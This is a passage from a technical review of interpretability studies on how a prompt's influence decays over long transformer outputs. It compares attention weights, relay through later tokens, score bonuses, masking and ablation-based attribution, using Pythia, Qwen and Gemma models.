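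| Tokens since the prompt | Added by layer 1, direct | Added by layer 2, direct | Added by layer 2, relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The direct part of the prompt's influence falls by a factor of five, but the part relayed through other tokens falls by only a third. As the text grows, the prompt receives a smaller share of attention, while more tokens carry information from it. Each further layer passes this information on again, which explains why α is lowest in the deep layers of untrained models.

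Xiang measured the two parts at several stages of Pythia-160m's training. These are the results for layer 11, the last one measured:

| Training step | α, direct | α, relay | α, whole offset | Relay's share of the squared offset near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 97% |
| 512 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |
| 143,000 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 53% |

At the start of training, relay carried nearly everything and hardly faded. By step 512, about a billion tokens into training, it had begun to fade. In the finished model, the whole offset fell faster than either the direct part or the relay part, because the two pointed in partly opposite directions. For example, if the direct part falls by half, from 4 to 2, while relay stays at −1, the total falls by two thirds, from 3 to 1. The 53% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much prompt information travels by relay, and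 Xiang treats only the total as reliable at this stage.

### Why attention to the prompt gives the wrong rate

If attention to the prompt measured the prompt's influence, it would fall at the same rate as the offset. In Pythia-160m, the two rates matched only around training steps 512 to 1,000, whether or not Xiang weighted attention by the value vectors.

Before that stage, attention to the prompt falls faster than the prompt's influence does, because the weights don't include influence passed on through later tokens. An analyst who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the prompt's influence was fading by dilution.

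Attention sinks distort the comparison later in training. The weight on the first token stayed at or below 0.003 until step 1,000 and reached 0.089 in layer 7 by the end of training. Sinks and punctuation marks in the prompt can then account for most of the attention weight on the prompt. If both prompts start with the same token, that token has the same value vector in both runs and gives no information about which prompt the model received.

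Weighting by the length of the value vector doesn't solve this problem. A comma can have a long value vector that is almost the same for both prompts. The offset depends on the difference between the two vectors, which we can't calculate from a single run.

The agreement at steps 512 to 1,000 is also weaker evidence that attention tracks influence than it appears. At step 512, relay still made up 88% of the late squared offset in layer 11. Attention to the prompt happened to fall at the right rate there, even though most of the information came through relay.

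Even direct attention doesn't follow dilution smoothly. In the first layer of the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt followed 1/t on average, but it oscillated by about 30% around that line. This is how much it fell each time the distance doubled, compared with the factor of about 2 that dilution predicts:

| Tokens since the prompt | Factor by which attention fell |
|---|---|
| 64 to 128 | 1.9 |
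| 128 to 256 | 1.3 |
| 256 to 512 | 2.4 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1.6 |

A study covering only 256 to 1,024 tokens would find that attention to the prompt fell faster than dilution, and one covering only 128 to 256 tokens would find the opposite. Xiang ruled out three possible causes of the matching swings in the offset: the structure of the text, a sink specific to one prompt, and a bias in the estimate. Rotary position encoding is a plausible cause, but Xiang did not test it.

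### Raising the prompt's scores

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang added a bonus to the score of every prompt token except the first:

bonus = s × ln((q + 1)/P)

Here P is the number of prompt tokens and q is the current token's position counted from zero, so q + 1 is the number of visible tokens. This is the same kind of bonus that LaPA² gives to a prefix. At s = 1 it roughly cancels dilution, with these effects on α in Pythia-160m:

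| Training step | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.07 | 0.35 → 0.06 |
| 512 | 0.70 → 0.10 | 0.77 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.26 |
| 143,000 | 0.98 → 0.29 | 0.56 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.25 |

The bonus removed nearly all of the decay in the untrained model and most of it in the trained one. The remaining decay exponent of 0.10 in the untrained model's first layer may come from the formula itself. With a 26-token prompt and otherwise even attention, the prompt's share still falls from about 80% shortly after the prompt to 51% after 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1.

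Xiang also adjusted the bonus for each head until its attention to a typical prompt token stopped falling. In the trained model, the offset then grew with distance, so constant attention did not mean constant influence. This version raised perplexity by at least 140%, so it is useless in practice and the model was operating far from normal.

As a placebo, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows α and the increase in perplexity for the trained Pythia-160m.

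| s | Prompt bonus, layer 6 | Prompt bonus, layer 11 | Perplexity | Placebo, layer 6 | Placebo, layer 11 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | – | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.48 | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.34 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

In layer 11 the placebo did much less than the real bonus, which supports Xiang's view that attention to the prompt itself slows the decay. In layer 6, however, the placebo at s = 1 produced about half the reduction. Xiang's explanation is that the text just after the prompt already carries traces of the prompt, so raising attention to that text strengthens relay, in which case the placebo wasn't a neutral control.

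Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the decay in these networks. The untrained model supports this well because its attention is nearly even. The conclusion is less certain for trained models, because a growing bonus would also offset a gradual drop in the prompt's scores. The bonus's success therefore doesn't show whether it corrected dilution or falling scores.

The bonus also changed what models wrote. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote entirely in French in 31% of long outputs without the bonus and 94% with s = 0.5. But in conversations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a constant bonus of the same average size worked about as well as one that grew with length. Both bonuses therefore seem to help by giving the instruction more attention, whether or not they track dilution. In single long replies, the bonus made the larger model talk about the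 instruction itself much more often.

A prompt can also affect later text indirectly, by shaping the first generated words, which then shape the later ones. The hidden-state experiment deliberately excludes this route. When the models wrote freely, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of text 512 tokens later. Its accuracy was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Smaller details of the prompt were no longer detectable. These figures come from only three prompts per model and their variants.

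The study is a preprint from October 2026 by one independent researcher, and no one else appears to have repeated the measurements. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the split into direct reading and relay was measured only in Pythia-160m. The offset measurements used models without instruction training, and a prompt's influence may fade at a different rate in a chatbot.

### Masking a context

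Masking tests dependence on a passage more directly by preventing the model from attending to it. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used masking on Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small Google model, in a task that involved labelling online comments. They improved the model's performance in three ways without changing its parameters: by rewriting the instruction, by adding learned vectors at the input, and by adding learned keys and values in every layer.

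Blocking attention to the added context returned the model's performance to its original level in all three cases, so the gains depended on access to that context. This doesn't show what the context contributed. For the rewritten instruction, most of the gain disappeared when the researchers stopped scoring the order of the labels, so the model had mainly learned the required format from the new text.

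Their placebo, meaningless padding of the same length, changed the hidden states considerably and made performance worse. A large change in hidden states alone therefore does not show that a model uses a passage well. Xiang's offset avoids part of this problem by comparing two real prompts, but it measures what the hidden states retain, not what affects the output.

For each comment, Aleksandrov and colleagues then took the difference between the hidden states produced by two kinds of context and added it to one of those states at layer 20. This closed 83% to 92% of the gap between the models' next-token predictions. Adding the average difference over all comments to the original model worked no better than adding a random vector of the same length, so the useful difference was specific to each comment.

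They also trained a small correction to the model's hidden states that runs without the added context. It recovered 89% of the gain from the input vectors and 79% of the gain from the layer-by-layer keys and values. Although the model normally needed attention to the context, the correction could replace most of the effect.

### Learning head weights from ablations

An ablation removes part of the input and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. Ablations measure influence more directly than attention does, but each one requires another run of the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) proposes using attention patterns to form hypotheses and ablations to test them.

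*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method called AT2, which learns to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict the effects of ablations. Once trained, AT2 estimates these effects from the attention weights, without new ablations for each response.

A small example shows why learned head weights can help. Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
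|---|---|---|
| Attention from head 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Attention from head 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Average of the two heads | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Measured effect of removing the sentence | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The average ranks B first, although removing A does ten times as much damage. With one coefficient per head, setting head 1's to 0 and head 2's to 10 reproduces both effects. In practice, finding out which heads are informative takes many ablations.

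AT2 reportedly matches the quality of earlier methods that need much more computation, and it can trace a response to parts of the prompt or to the model's own earlier reasoning. This shows that attention weights contain information about influence even when a plain average hides it. But a head with a large coefficient doesn't necessarily transmit the influence. It could get that coefficient because it attends to the same sentences as the heads that do.

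If such a method uses raw weights, dilution can make the predicted effects too small in longer texts, although it doesn't change the ranking of the sentences. Adding length as an input, as AggTruth does, could reduce this error.

### Matching the test to the claim

These tests support different conclusions, even when they concern the same passage of a prompt.

| Test | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
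|---|---|---|
| Comparing attention with gradients or ablations | Attention ranks tokens much as the other measure does | Whether attention transmits the influence |
| Shuffling or replacing attention weights | The output depends on where these heads attend | Whether other weights could give the same output |
| Masking a passage from all later tokens | The output depended on access to the passage | Whether the final steps read it directly or by relay |
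| Masking a passage only from a late step onwards | The remaining steps still read it directly | How much it contributed before that step |
| Raising a passage's attention scores | More attention can strengthen its effect | Whether too little attention caused the original problem |
| Changing the prompt but keeping the later text fixed | The hidden states retain information about the prompt | Whether the output uses it, and what the text itself would carry |

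If an intervention doesn't change the output, the conclusion depends on which routes information could still take to reach it. For example, a model that still answers correctly after losing an image halfway through its reasoning may have relied on relay or on the text already written.

Masking a passage also shifts its attention weight to other tokens, which can itself harm the model's output, as the tests on attention sinks showed. A useful control is to mask an irrelevant passage that receives a similar amount of attention.

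Running the same test at different steps helps separate the routes. Suppose a prompt states a deadline that the model needs at step 1,000. If masking the deadline from the start makes the answer wrong but masking it from step 500 doesn't, the model must have passed the information on before step 500. The researcher can test whether it did so in words by replacing any mention of the deadline in the generated text, recomputing the hidden states with the deadline still masked from step 500, and checking the answer again. If the answer stays correct, the information probably passed through the hidden states.
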